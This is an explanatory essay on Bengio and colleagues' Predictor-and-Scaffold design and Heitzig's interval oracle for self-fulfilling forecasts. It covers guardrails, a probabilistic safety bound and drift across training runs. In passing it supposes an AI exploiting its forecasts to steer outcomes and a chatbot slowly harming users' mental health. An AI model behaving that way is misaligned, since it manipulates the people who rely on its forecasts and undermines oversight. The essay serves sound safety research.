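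A separate program, the Scaffold, selects what to publish. It uses the Predictor to estimate what would follow from each possible announcement and looks for announcements that would prove correct. For the bank-run function with three fixed points, it would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It then selects one by a written rule that people can audit. For example, if the rule is to pick the answer least likely to lead to a specified harm, it prints 0.1. When no announcement would be correct, it can print the one that comes closest, such as 0.5 in the case of the central bank with a rescue threshold.

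The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the risk of a specified harm with and without publishing the answer, and withholds the answer if publishing it adds too much risk. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they will and a 30 per cent chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

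The system as a whole therefore does choose among outcomes. A newspaper that prints 0.1 to save a bank is steering depositors. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the steering comes from a rule that people wrote and can inspect. But the rule is only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm, and somebody has to decide which harms count.

### The safety bound

Could training produce a dangerous Predictor by chance, even though nothing rewards danger? Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They prove that

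P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

All the Predictors that random initial settings could produce can be sorted into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous ones within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

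The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. The argument for a small C is that the consequences of deployment don't affect training, so training has no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. The guardrail would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If each miss had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the chance would be 10^(−20,000).

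They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors are often far from independent. For example, a Predictor that has not learned that flattery can harm vulnerable people might miss the danger in every conversation for the same reason. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but a failed search would not prove it.

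Bengio and colleagues also list several limits of the theorem. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse correct answers. Its standard of truth is the ideal conclusion from the dataset, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would not count as one. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were perfect, which may not hold, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful. The guarantee applies only to a single Predictor, not to several that interact or to agents that people build on top of one.

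The formal definition of consequence-invariance still permits some steering of events. It requires training to treat possible futures alike if they were equally likely beforehand and share the same past. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where any forecast that gives a move to the right a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true. A Predictor that satisfies the condition cannot steer the marker to a chosen point on the right, because it would have to steer equally towards the matching point on the left. But it could hold the marker at zero, which is its own mirror image, and this would make the marker's position easier to predict.

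Outside critics mostly dispute the distinction between predicting and acting. A program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player, without any change to the program, as soon as somebody plays the move it grades highest. Likewise, someone who asks a Predictor how to cure cancer may get a plan whose first step is to build an AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, but whether it does depends on how well it estimates harm.

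Other critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, because passive records leave open whether one thing caused another or both had a common cause. Defenders reply that the records hold more causal information than correlations alone, because causes come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The problem is especially serious for self-fulfilling forecasts, since historical data contain no reactions to a Predictor that did not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. It is not yet known how well lessons from these situations would apply to frightened depositors.

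### When the next dataset includes the last forecast

The dataset is fixed only for one training run. Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to include, as ordinary observations, what happened after earlier forecasts. The data can therefore reflect a Predictor's influence on events, although no run rewards the Predictor for that influence.

The coin example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the first Predictor uses experiments that measured how strongly announcements move the coin, and old tosses in which the coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time without an announcement. The Scaffold publishes the fixed point, 0.75, and the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Now suppose the next run estimates the coin's natural rate from only these new tosses, and nobody recorded the forecasts. The new Predictor treats 0.75 as the natural rate, adds the effect of an announcement, and arrives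 at 0.8125. The run after that arrives at 0.828.

The forecasts approach 0.833. A system exploiting its influence would output the same exaggerated figure, but here it results from counting the influence twice. Keeping the old tosses in the dataset, as Bengio and colleagues intend, would slow the drift. Recording every published forecast with its outcome would prevent it, because the Predictor could then learn how the coin behaves after each forecast.

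Past records don't help when responses to a forecast have eliminated the evidence needed to check it. For example, if doctors withdraw life support after every bleak prognosis, there are no records of how such patients fare when they stay on it. An honest Predictor should then report great uncertainty about whether they would survive with continued support.

Funders and customers aren't bound by consequence-invariance as developers are, so they can also bring selection back between runs by favouring the forecaster with the better record.

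### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them. His oracle reports a set of probabilities so that it doesn't have to choose among several correct answers. A capable system could learn to exploit that choice.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the actual probability of success, and with no forecast the probability is 0.4. It isn't enough to require that the oracle report a set containing the probability that results from its announcement. The set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information.

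Heitzig therefore asks for more. The founder might narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. Let f(C′) be the chance of success if she acts on the set C′. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A self-consistent set contains exactly the probabilities that can result when she acts on some part of it. The empty set counts as a part, and acting on it means acting without a forecast, so every self-consistent set includes 0.4. Enlarging a set keeps all its existing parts, so it can add reactions but not remove any. A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski therefore guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set exists, even if f has jumps, and the oracle reports that set.

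The set can be built step by step, starting empty. Without a forecast the chance is 0.4, so 0.4 goes in. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to 0.31, so 0.31 goes in too. The next number to add is the chance that would result from announcing both numbers, and the process continues in the same way. In Heitzig's full example, where ambiguity also unsettles the founder, the result is an awkward set that fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and includes isolated points up to 0.4.

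The answer is simpler if it must be an interval. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast. He assumes that higher forecasts never lower the outcome, that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, and that an interval never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. For the startup, the forecasts go 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and so on down to 0.10, so the oracle reports 0.10 to 0.40.

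The same rule can be applied to earlier examples, supposing that readers treat a range like its midpoint.

| Question | Correct single forecasts | Without a forecast | Interval reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll with a bandwagon effect | 56.7% | 54% | 54% to 56.7% |
| The coin | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.75 |
| The startup | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Bank with emergency loans | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 to 0.8 |

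The interval is narrow when influence is weak, and it shrinks to a single number when there is none. But it can be wide even when only one forecast is correct. For the bank with emergency loans, a newspaper would be exactly right only if it printed 0.5, yet the rule produces an interval nearly half as wide as the whole scale. The interval theorem does not apply there because a higher forecast lowers the outcome. The interval has to cover all the corrections, which jump from 0.8 to 0.32 and back up to 0.61.

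The startup's answer also omits 0.8 and 0.9, although either forecast would come true. Heitzig defends this by arguing that a founder who starts from 0.4 would never reach them. He also offers a wider version that includes every correct forecast, which here gives 0.1 to 0.9. A founder who read that range would end up with a chance of about 0.41, almost where she started. The oracle cannot choose between the two versions, so the founder's prospects depend on which one its designers pick.

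Heitzig suggests his rule as a way for the Scaffold to settle ties without discretion, though the Scaffold publishes one number and his oracle publishes a set. The two approaches can also give different answers. If the bank with three fixed points had a 0.7 chance of a run without a forecast, his oracle would report 0.7 to 0.9. A Scaffold that preferred the least harmful correct answer would publish 0.1, making a run unlikely. A system cannot exploit a rule that ignores which outcomes are better, but such a rule also does not protect depositors.

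Sets are hard to score, too. If the oracle earned a reward whenever its set contained the true probability, it would always report 0 to 1, and any extra reward for narrow sets would give it something to trade off against accuracy. Heitzig avoids this by scoring single probabilities instead of the set. A network inside the oracle predicts a probability for each possible report, an ordinary proper scoring rule grades those predictions, and a separate search assembles the set. But outcomes can be observed only for the report that the oracle actually makes. To find the startup's interval, the network has to predict how the founder would react to 0.40, to 0.31 and to silence, none of which she ever receives. Occasional erasures would show what happens after silence. For the other reports, the oracle would have to publish forecasts that differ from its own predictions, or rely on the network's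 untested predictions.
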